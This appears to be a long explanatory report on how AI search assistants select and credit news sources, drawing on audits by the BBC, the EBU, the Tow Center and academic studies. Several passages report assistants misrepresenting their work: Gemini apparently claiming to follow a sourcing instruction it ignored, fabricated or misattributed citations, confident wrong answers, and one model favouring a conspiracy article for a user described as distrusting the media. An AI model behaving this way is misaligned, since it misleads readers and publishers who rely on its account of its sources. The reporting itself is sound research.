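Search Engine Land gives cost as the reason. Using scraped results and opening pages costs money and takes time, so OpenAI would naturally save both for people who pay and are willing to wait. This is plausible, but it is RESONEO's inference and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is right, it affects most of ChatGPT's users, since by the same account more than 90% of them don't pay.

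Free users may also get no search at all. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information, but Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that most answers to free users who had not logged in involved no search. Paying users can also get answers without a search. Mohanadasan tried ten questions that plainly called for current information, and ChatGPT answered three of them from training alone. One of the three asked for the latest treatment guidelines for type 2 diabetes, a question that a newsroom's own rules would not allow it to answer from memory. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

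A subscription does not explain all of the differences. Mohanadasan compared three accounts. A free account in Italy showed only results from OpenAI's index, even for small local sites. On his own paid account in the United Arab Emirates, 558 of 595 results came through Bright Data, and a third account, in Germany, received some results labeled "bing". After seeing the Italian results, he withdrew his earlier claim that OpenAI's index was reserved for publishers with licensing deals. RESONEO also found that the index treated publishers without deals the same way. Licensed publishers' pages did get 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the deals, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*.

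### The same prompt, ten times

ChatGPT does not always use the same search pipeline, even for one type of account. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources*, Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and collected 9,946 completed runs. OpenAI's index was the main source in 88.1% of them. The main pipeline changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts.

Green then compared the addresses that ChatGPT retrieved in different runs of the same prompt. The overlap was 0.273 when both runs used the same pipeline and 0.149 when they used different ones. For whole websites, the figures were 0.265 and 0.155. He does not define the measure, but the usual one divides the number of shared addresses by the total number of distinct addresses across both runs. On that definition, two runs that retrieved ten pages each would share about four pages with the same pipeline, and between two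 and three with different ones.

The first number may be the more surprising, since most of the pages changed even when the pipeline did not. The further drop may have occurred because different pipelines find different pages, as RESONEO's results also suggest. But Green found that prompts about current events were more likely to use the less common pipelines, and results for those prompts would probably change from run to run anyway. He could separate the two explanations by taking only the prompts that switched pipelines and comparing runs that used the same pipeline with runs that used different ones. He collected his data through Bright Data, so it may not match what people get when they use ChatGPT directly.

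Many academic audits query OpenAI's API, which may not behave like ChatGPT. Search Engine Land reports that agreement between the two on which brands to mention was between 0.23 and 0.27, where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement between different modes of ChatGPT was only 0.25 to 0.37, so an audit's findings about one mode may not hold for another.

### A preference for official pages

Several researchers noticed ChatGPT looking for official sources. Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT had added the word "official" to 17 search queries across his last 30 conversations. He also found that each conversation has a hidden message whose name refers to sources and filters, though OpenAI removes the text before it reaches the browser. He concluded that this message contains an instruction to look for official pages, but the model could equally have learned the habit in training, and nobody outside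 OpenAI can check.

The preference seems to have grown in August. Searchable, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, reported that the share of ChatGPT's queries limited to one named website rose from about 0.1% to about 20%. The number of pages that ChatGPT showed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, though Searchable could not tell whether ChatGPT was reading more pages or only showing more of those it read. Regulators gained most, and sites that earn commission on the products they review lost. RESONEO found these single-site queries more often in paid modes, where they made up 58% of queries at high effort. In October, Southern reported that government health, research and regulator sites had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources, while explainer sites had fallen.

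A query restricted to the regulator's website can answer a question about the size of Ohio's rate increase. But Searchable also found that, for 86% of the brands it tracks, ChatGPT was citing the brand's own website more often than two weeks earlier, and a company has a stake in what its official website says. A query restricted to the utility's site cannot return the newspaper's investigation, however good the investigation is. The model must also choose a site before it runs such a query, which favors organizations already prominent in its training data.

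### Unannounced changes

On July 21, the label that identified each result's pipeline disappeared from the data. It had been outsiders' most direct evidence of the pipeline, and they had learned to read it only weeks earlier. OpenAI never promised to provide the label and may have removed it for an ordinary engineering reason. RESONEO, which had found the label in 760 of its 1,249 answers, now infers the pipeline from the length and format of titles and snippets. The consultancy says this method is right about 98% of the time. Its August figures on where free and paid results came from depend on the method.

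Citation patterns have also changed suddenly. seoClarity, a search-marketing company, recorded sharp drops in ChatGPT's citations on March 8 and April 19, 2026, followed by a recovery in May, and concluded that the pattern was volatility rather than decline. According to SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, ChatGPT's switch from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5 on May 23 changed which sites it cited and reduced the average number of sources per answer from 30.9 to 28.4. In August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from 3.83% to an average of 0.52% within days, according to Stacked Marketer's *Reddit's ChatGPT citations almost disappear*. Promptwatch, which collected the Reddit figures, cautioned in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) that they showed when the change happened but not why, and that a fault in its data collection was possible.

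Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations to major news publishers fell by up to 90% in November, while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. The 90% figure is the worst case, so the typical loss was presumably smaller. The steady rankings make it unlikely that the publishers' pages had become worse, and they fit RESONEO's finding that free answers mostly do not depend on Google. OpenAI might have changed the model, the index or the mix of pipelines, or decided to rely less on news sites, but these possibilities would look much the same from outside.

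Social media lost ground in ChatGPT along with publishers. ChatGPT was citing it 44% less, while Google's AI products were citing it 52% more (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*). Google, like OpenAI, makes such changes without notice. Seer Interactive's *Gemini's Citation Usage Decreased by 23pp* describes an unexplained drop of 23 percentage points in how often Google's Gemini gave citations. Google does announce the main updates to its ordinary search rankings, so publishers know when an update may have affected them.

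### What an editor could defend

Some of ChatGPT's search behaviour resembles practice at newsrooms such as Reuters and the BBC. The pages it opened in thinking mode were mostly regulatory documents, official pages and other primary sources, which a careful reporter would also consult. Reporters, like ChatGPT, read much more than they credit. For a simple fact, such as the date when new electricity rates begin, a snippet from the regulator's website may be enough.

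The editor could not defend crediting the Ohio newspaper with a finding when the model's only source for it was a headline and 35 words. A link that came from the model's training would be even harder to defend, because readers take a citation to mean that the information came from that page.

OpenAI warns users that citations may be faulty and tells them to check, but the warning applies equally to every link, and users cannot tell which pages the model read. ChatGPT's records separate opened pages from the rest, so OpenAI could mark the opened pages in the answer. Readers would then know which citations to check first.

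Charging for deeper research is reasonable, since searching costs money, but a free answer looks just as well supported as a paid one. A newspaper normally tells readers when a short item is based on a press release. ChatGPT could likewise display a note when it has made only one quick search and opened no pages.

Editors also drop sources, sometimes overnight, but they can usually explain why. If OpenAI deliberately reduced publishers' citations in November, it should have told them why. It may also have done so by accident, perhaps without noticing. The company already publishes dated notes when it changes a model. If it did the same for changes to search, publishers could tell whether a sudden loss of citations followed a decision by OpenAI, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how it ranks any particular page.

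## Which news outlets AI search products cite

Yang's 2025 study provides the most detailed count of news citations by AI search products. It uses records from AI Search Arena, a website where people type a question, compare answers from two AI models and can vote for the better one.

Yang studied 24,069 conversations that visitors to a site for comparing AI models had from March to May 2025 with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Yang matched the 366,087 citations in the answers against a list of news sites and found that 9% went to news outlets. The share was about 19% for OpenAI and 8% for the other two companies. The visitors asked their own questions, so the results are more realistic than those of an audit that uses questions written by researchers. But visitors to such a site are not typical news readers, and most of their questions were not about politics.

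Models from the same company were much more alike in the news outlets they cited than models from different companies. Yang compared how pairs of models divided their news citations among outlets, on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (the same proportions). Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models relied heavily on two news agencies, Reuters (22.8% of their news citations) and the AP (12.2%). Google's most cited outlet was indiatimes.com, which hosts the Times of India (4.3%), and Perplexity's was the BBC (3.2%).

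All of these models are now out of date, but different companies' models still rely on different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced how five models researched that year's US Senate races and reported that Grok relied on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia.

### How concentrated the citations are

In Yang's data, the 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Heavy use of news agencies isn't necessarily bad, since many sites reprint agency reports and it is better to cite the original. But a top-20 share ignores how the remaining citations are divided, so Yang also calculated the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every outlet has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one outlet has almost all of them:

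G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2U²x̄)

U is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations that outlet i received, and x̄ is the average per outlet. The double sum adds up the differences in citations between every pair of outlets, counting each pair twice.

Suppose an engine cites three outlets 8, 1 and 1 times. The first outlet differs from each of the others by 7, so the differences add up to 4 × 7 = 28 when each pair is counted in both orders. The average number of citations is 10/3, so the divisor is 2 × 3² × 10/3 = 60. The coefficient is 28/60, or about 0.47.

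OpenAI had the highest score, 0.83, as expected from its top-20 share. Perplexity (0.77) scored higher than Google (0.69), even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share, because it cited many outlets only once or twice. It cited 1,430 outlets in all, compared with 881 for Google and 707 for OpenAI.

Citing more outlets can raise an engine's Gini coefficient if it cites the added outlets rarely. For example, an engine that cites five outlets ten times each has a coefficient of 0. If it also cites ten more outlets once each, the original five's share of citations falls from 100% to 83%, but the coefficient rises to 0.5 because most outlets now have far fewer citations than the leaders.

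Yang's version of the Gini coefficient leaves out any outlet that a company never cited, so a higher score can mean that an engine cites more small outlets, which most critics of concentration would welcome. Citing the Ohio newspaper once would have raised Perplexity's score very slightly, while ignoring it had no effect. Counting all 1,795 news outlets in the data for every company, with a zero for each outlet the company never cited, changes the scores to about 0.93 for OpenAI, 0.85 for Google and 0.82 for Perplexity, which makes Perplexity the least concentrated of the three. Perplexity also had the most chances to cite small outlets, because its models gave about nine citations per answer and OpenAI's gave fewer than two.

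A measure of concentration also needs a baseline. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares how five AI products divided their citations among each country's news sites with how readers divided their visits. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares, so small outlets add little to it. In the five-outlet example, adding the ten small outlets lowers this index from 2,000 to about 1,420, while the Gini coefficient rises.

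In the median country, every product's citations were more concentrated among news outlets than readers' visits were, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. The outlet the products cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

Nobody seems to have repeated Yang's full analysis with 2026 models. Carragher and Carley come closest, but they partly reuse the same Arena records, and their main data come from a commercial set of mostly English questions. They acknowledge that some extra concentration may be unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

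If all US search traffic followed the citations in AI Overviews, ownership of the news audience would become 33% more concentrated, according to one calculation. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 raises the same measure by about 10%. Few readers click on these citations, so the comparison is a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

### Do the citations lean left?

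Yang measured each outlet's political lean using scores from a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their US voter registration records. The scores run from −1, for outlets shared mostly by Democrats, to +1, for outlets shared mostly by Republicans. Yang treated scores between −0.33 and 0.33 as center.

By this measure, center outlets received 85.2% of OpenAI's news citations and roughly three-quarters of Google's and Perplexity's. Nearly all the rest went to left-leaning outlets, which received 14.5% of OpenAI's citations, 26.3% of Google's and 23.6% of Perplexity's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%, respectively. Yang calls this a "pronounced liberal bias". Among answers to English questions, a large gap remained after Yang controlled for the questions' topics and wording and the users' countries.

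An outlet's audience is an imperfect measure of its politics, especially for foreign outlets. RBC, a Russian business news site, and Sina, a Chinese web portal, count as left-leaning, presumably because the few Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. El País and Le Monde also count as left-leaning. The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian count as center, although AllSides places all three to the left. These errors shift the left-leaning share in opposite directions, and they are too small to explain the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning shares. Without El País, Le Monde and RBC, OpenAI's left-leaning share would still be more than 30 times its right-leaning share.

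Whether the gap is a bias depends on what share of citations right-leaning outlets should have had. The citations plainly fall short of an equal share for each side, but that baseline makes little sense for most questions. If an engine has found a good article about Ohio's electricity bills, adding a worse one from the other side of politics just to even the count would be false balance.

The supply of articles available to an engine is a better baseline for judging its citations. If few right-leaning outlets have covered a topic, or if they block the engine's crawler, their low share of citations doesn't show that the engine favors left-leaning outlets. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested for political preference with supply held equal. The study gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections.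 Each set had three articles from left-leaning publishers, three from center publishers, three from right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

The first three citations from each of the six models still leaned left on average. Hagar subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and divided by the number of articles, up to three. The scores ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This means GPT-6.1 Sol cited about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article per answer, while Claude Fable 5.1 cited one more in roughly every three answers.

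So unequal supply doesn't seem to explain the whole lean, but Hagar used only five questions, and the articles may not have been equally useful. He took most of them from a collection of articles that real AI products had cited. That collection had too few right-leaning articles on three of the five questions, so he had to find others, which may have been less relevant.

Another approach is to compare the cited outlets' audiences with the population. In Iceland, this produced the opposite result. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) matched the news outlets cited by an AI information service to a national survey of media use. Outlets with right-leaning audiences received 57% of the matched citations. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The sample had only 153 matched citations, but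 it shows that AI search doesn't lean left everywhere. An audience baseline also favors popular outlets, and popularity is a poor reason to prefer a national network to the Ohio newspaper on a question that only the newspaper has investigated.

The remaining baseline is accuracy. Yang rated quality with scores that other researchers had combined from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check (a website that rates news outlets) and similar lists. High-quality outlets made up 96.2% of OpenAI's citations to rated outlets, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. If low-quality outlets are more common on the right, as research on links shared on Twitter suggests, an engine that chose only by accuracy would cite right-leaning outlets less, but that seems unlikely to account for a ratio of almost 50 to one. Yang did not compare left- and right-leaning outlets with the same quality score, which would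 test this directly.

For factual questions, accuracy is the baseline that serves readers best. By that standard, an engine would be biased if it cited a right-leaning outlet less often than an equally accurate left-leaning one when both had reported the same facts. Yang's and Hagar's results give good reason to suspect this bias but do not establish it.

### Comparisons with ordinary search

Readers who switch from ordinary search to AI products may see fewer news outlets. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025, and ran the same topics through Google News. Google News listed about 20 different outlets per topic, compared with 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed 15, but its difference from Google News could be due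 to chance.

The Claude and GPT lists leaned further right than Google News, and Gemini's leaned slightly further left. This doesn't contradict Yang, because a list can contain more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still lean further right than Google News. Similarly, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites, and more center and right-leaning ones, than Google's ordinary results. A study of these products would probably report a left-wing bias if its baseline were an even left-right split, and a shift to the right if its baseline were Google.

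The reliability results also depended on which ratings were used. Media Bias/Fact Check rated GPT-4o mini's outlets as more factual than those in Google News, and Claude's as slightly less factual. By Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, all three models did better than Google News. Claude listed many government and campaign-group sites, and Wikipedia's list may cover too few of them to affect Claude's score.

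Ordinary search and AI answers often draw on different pages. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google's search engine and to Gemini, and recorded any AI Overviews that appeared (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). The average overlap (shared pages divided by all distinct pages) was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each product listed about nine pages, so an AI Overview typically shared fewer than three with the search results below it.

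Chance explains only part of the difference, because two runs of the same query overlapped by 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Low overlap also occurs between conventional search engines. In a smaller test that also took account of rank, Google's and Bing's results were even less similar to each other than Google's search results were to those of its own AI products.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, shows nearly the same level of agreement as Grossman and colleagues found. Dividing the pages shared by AI Overviews and Google's top five results by all distinct pages, as they did, gives about 0.20. The paper reports a higher figure, 44.4%, because it measures the share of Google's top five pages that the overviews cited and ignores the many pages that appeared only in the overviews.

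Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary search relied more on the 1,000 most popular sites than AI Overviews did, while Aral and colleagues found the reverse. The teams used different popularity rankings and queries, and Grossman's team simulated a phone in New Jersey while Aral's searched in 243 countries. Grossman's team found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points across all sources, so a different ranking could easily reverse it. The gap was much larger for the top position, which popular sites held in 52.7% of ordinary searches and 40.0% of AI Overviews. A well-known newspaper may therefore lose its prominent position without losing many citations.

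AI search products can cite different sources and still give similar answers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews from Google and Baidu, in Chinese and English. The overviews were fairly similar in meaning, with median scores between 0.70 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the overlap between the sites they cited was never above 0.034. The two measures are not directly comparable, according to the study, but a reader could still get much the same explanation from either company, with links to quite different publishers.

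### Citations of AI-written pages

Some of the pages that AI products cite are written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 distinct pages cited in the answers. They could read the text of 19,154 pages. Of these, Pangram, an AI-writing detector, classified about 16% as AI-written.

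Copilot had the highest rate, 27.8%, followed by Gemini with 14.7%, Perplexity with 9.4% and ChatGPT with 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure appears to be a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read, so its comparable rate is probably nearer 10%.

The researchers tested Pangram before relying on it. It correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written material, it missed 31%. If it missed AI-written pages at the same rate among the cited pages, their true share would be about 23%. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers couldn't confirm that AI had written all 105 articles.

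Most of the AI-written pages came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them, and two-thirds of the sites that had any had only one. Spreading citations widely helps small publishers, but a company can check 25 large sites much more easily than several thousand small ones.

Many AI-written pages probably contain no reporting of their own. This is a bigger problem than errors, which a careful editor may have caught. If someone uses AI to turn the Ohio utility's press release into an explainer, citing both makes one interested source look like two. If the explainer summarizes the newspaper's investigation, citing it credits the wrong site. Engines should treat AI-written pages as copies unless they contain original evidence.

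### What users want from sources

Yang took 1,534 comparisons from AI Search Arena in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, and estimated how differences between the answers affected the chance of winning. Longer answers tended to win. The political lean and quality of the cited outlets had no statistically significant effect, and neither did the share of citations that went to news. These results give little support to an argument AI companies might make, that users will abandon a product that relies on poor sources.

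Right-leaning outlets received about 1% of news citations, and low-quality outlets were also uncommon, so the test could hardly have detected a preference for or against either. The result therefore doesn't prove that users are indifferent.

People say in surveys, such as the UK one about BBC News, that they care about accuracy. The BBC reports that its own audience research found people are more likely to trust an AI answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even when the answer is wrong. The BBC has an interest in this result, but the finding is plausible.

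The surveys and the votes can both be right, because a familiar name may raise trust in an answer without deciding which of two answers a person prefers, particularly if both cite outlets the person recognizes. Many users probably don't look closely at the sources either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from a panel of 900 people in the US, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. Aral and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

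Readers therefore seem to find citations reassuring without checking them, and a company that tunes its product to users' votes has little reason to improve its sources. Such a company needs a separate standard for sources and people who test whether the product meets it.

AI products change which outlets they cite when given information about the user. Hagar repeated his election questions with a one-sentence memory about the user, like those chatbots can save from earlier conversations. A memory that the user liked a publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the citations to the right by about one article in every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left.

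Minici and colleagues found no significant change when they told models about a reader's politics, age, sex and wealth. They used older models and asked only for lists of news articles, so their result may not apply to current products that write full answers.

Hagar also tested the models with a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24% without it. The other two Claude models showed no clear change, and OpenAI's three models never cited such an article. An answer may cite a false claim in order to correct it, so these figures don't show how often the answers misled anyone. Still, an answer engine can fairly choose a newspaper because the reader likes it, if the alternatives are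 equally good, but the reader's distrust of the media doesn't make a false story better evidence.

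## AI answers graded by newsroom standards

Someone has to read an AI answer alongside its sources to find out whether it repeated what the BBC, for example, reported. Counting citations can show only that the answer linked to the BBC. The largest published study of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

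Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news. In total, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers, and the organizers did not tell them which assistant had written each one.

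The journalists graded accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added value judgments that the cited source had not made. Newsroom codes have similar requirements. An issue was "significant" if it materially affected the answer, such as an error that could mislead the reader. Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

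| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts (excluding quotes) | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini scored poorly overall because of its sourcing. It produced 57% of all the serious sourcing problems, and excluding it lowers the overall rate of these problems from 31% to 18%. Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors of the four, though it misquoted people most often.

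The assistants did best on simple facts that rarely change. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. Some earthquake answers repeated an early US estimate of more than 10,000 deaths without explaining that it came from a forecasting model, which estimated a 35% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths.

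### Fourteen sourcing failures

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors the journalists found into types, including 14 types of sourcing error. It is probably the closest thing to a newsroom sourcing code written for answer engines.

Six of the failures concern the choice of sources. One is citing a source with inadequate editorial control. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked why East Germany votes for the AfD, a far-right party, ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread for a claim about the collapse of socialism. The broadcaster objected that ChatGPT should have used journalism or academic research. The objection is right for a claim about what caused a voting pattern, but the thread could be fair evidence of how some Germans explain the pattern, if the answer described it that way. According to the toolkit, such cases require judgment. Gemini failed more clearly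 when it supported a statement about Greenland with a link to another of its own answers.

Satire is the wrong kind of source for a factual claim. Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. In another answer, it presented a joke about left-wing family dinners from a satirical Radio France column as a fact about Tesla owners. Sources can also be too old. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006.

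A list of approved outlets would not have prevented these mistakes, because almost any such list would include the BBC and Radio France. ARD, a German public broadcaster, also found assistants citing its audience forums instead of its news articles. An engine has to assess each individual page, including its date and whether it is news, comedy or readers' comments.

The toolkit also covers partisan sources. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. Those pages may well have the dates right, but the Belgian journalist who graded the answer noted that they omit the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay so long. Under the toolkit, an answer may use sources like these but should tell readers about their stake, as newsrooms do with interested sources.

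The other two failures in choosing sources are listing irrelevant ones and listing the wrong number. Perplexity listed nine pages from VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, and one was a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Under an answer about the Myanmar earthquake, it listed 19 links but referred to only three. The toolkit sets no correct number, but extra links like these make an answer look well researched and make it harder to check.

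The remaining eight failures concern what readers learn about the sources. An answer may have no sources, leave an important claim unsourced, or cite a page that does not contain the claim. It may also link to a page that readers cannot easily check or that never existed. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, worried that invented links to its site would make it appear to have deleted stories on polarizing topics.

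An assistant may also wrongly claim that an outlet has not covered a story, as Perplexity did about the Portuguese broadcaster RTP. When an outlet really has no coverage, the assistant can mistake that for a denial. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the Georgian broadcaster's site and wrote that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made a Nazi salute.

The last two failures are false or misleading credits. Gemini attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC. Perplexity wrote "according to RTBF" when citing articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies, although the bylines named the agency. Crediting the broadcaster instead of the agency can make one agency report look like several.

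The toolkit also deals with opinions. Gemini listed Sweden's SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, but SVT had only reported what critics said. An answer should name the person who made a claim as well as the newsroom that reported it. Such mistakes can also damage the newsroom, since 42% of adults in a BBC survey said errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original source less.

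The toolkit counts a paywalled page as a source that readers cannot easily check, which could do harm if companies applied the rule strictly. If the Ohio newspaper charges for access, an engine would be marked down for citing its investigation but not for citing a free rewrite. The rule would rarely hurt public broadcasters, since most don't have paywalls. A better rule would require a link to the original and recommend a free page as a second link.

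The list of sourcing failures also doesn't include leaving out a better source. The toolkit does cover missing facts and viewpoints elsewhere, but a grader would notice that the Ohio newspaper's findings were missing only if they already knew about them. The list doesn't require independent confirmation either, so an answer about electricity bills could pass all 14 tests with the utility's press release as its only source, as long as it identified the utility as an interested party.

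### Testing the design

The graders had a stake in the results. They worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants used, and the EBU wants regulators to consider making that material more prominent in AI products. Some of their complaints are debatable. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, for example, objected when ChatGPT described steps against climate change as "positive", because readers might attribute the opinion to NOS.

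But a broadcaster's own journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresents their work, and the criteria did not penalize answers for using other outlets. Many of the errors are also indisputable. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, three answers named him as the current pope, and one of them also gave the date of his death.

The consistency of the grading is a bigger concern. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, although the core questions were the same. Assistants may work better in some languages, but some graders may also have been stricter. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked the issues that graders had called significant, which would tend to remove false alarms rather than find missed errors. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists grading the same answer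 agreed.

The study also had no control group of human-written articles graded on the same form, and the EBU acknowledges that newsrooms make similar mistakes. The 45% figure therefore cannot show how much worse an assistant's answer is than a news article on the same question.

The wording of the prompts probably had a large effect on Gemini's results. Each broadcaster was advised to begin every question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Graders found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Gemini usually credited the broadcaster in the text but did not link to it. The EBU suspects that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without actually doing so. If so, ordinary users would see this less often, because they rarely request a particular broadcaster. The instruction explains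 less convincingly why 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page.

Other design choices helped the assistants. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test, and the organizers picked questions that most of the broadcasters had covered. The design made some errors more likely and others less likely, so the rate in ordinary use could have been higher or lower than 45%.

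Newer models have also replaced the ones the study tested, which were GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash in Gemini. The study's percentages describe mid-2025, but companies can still use its list of error types to decide what to test for.

### Earlier and later rounds

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers, compared with 37% of the 237 answers they graded in 2025. Serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and serious problems with context from 22% to 13%.

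The assistants probably improved between the two rounds, but it is hard to tell by how much because the rounds are not fully comparable. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the products may have improved more than the figures suggest. But the organizers of the second round had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving news, which assistants handle badly, and this may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

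Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% in the second. Some refusals were clearly wrong, as when Copilot would not discuss a major Norwegian case about a doctor accused of abusing patients. But assistants also answered questions when they should have admitted that the evidence was missing, a complaint one BBC grader made about Gemini.

The 2025 report contains no replies from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study. It was still using the 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer evidence may come from other organizations, such as the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, whose *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from its chatbot benchmark.

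### Identifying the original article

The EBU's graders could check whether a cited page matched an answer, but they often could not tell where the information had really come from. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center avoided this problem in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) by starting with articles they already had. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search products, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries.

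The products gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, although Google's ordinary search found each original within its first three results. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Copilot, unlike the others, declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

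Products that identified the right article could still link to the wrong page. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages. Perplexity Pro linked to reprints of Texas Tribune stories in three of ten cases, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune.

OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing its findings. OpenAI said it was working with publishers to make citations more accurate, and Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. xAI, Google and Perplexity did not immediately respond to questions from Fortune (2025).

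The test shows that these products could not reliably match a passage to its publisher, even when a plain search could. It does not measure how often ordinary answers credited the wrong publisher, because few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once, on products that have since changed. To credit the Ohio newspaper for a distinctive finding, an engine could run a plain search before it writes the answer.

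### Links without names

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested newer models with more natural questions. They took 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026 and asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about the same topics, with web search turned on. Some questions were general, such as one about malls and condo development around Toronto. Across the four models, 52% of answers to these general questions linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, 1% to 16% named the outlet whose article the question was based on.

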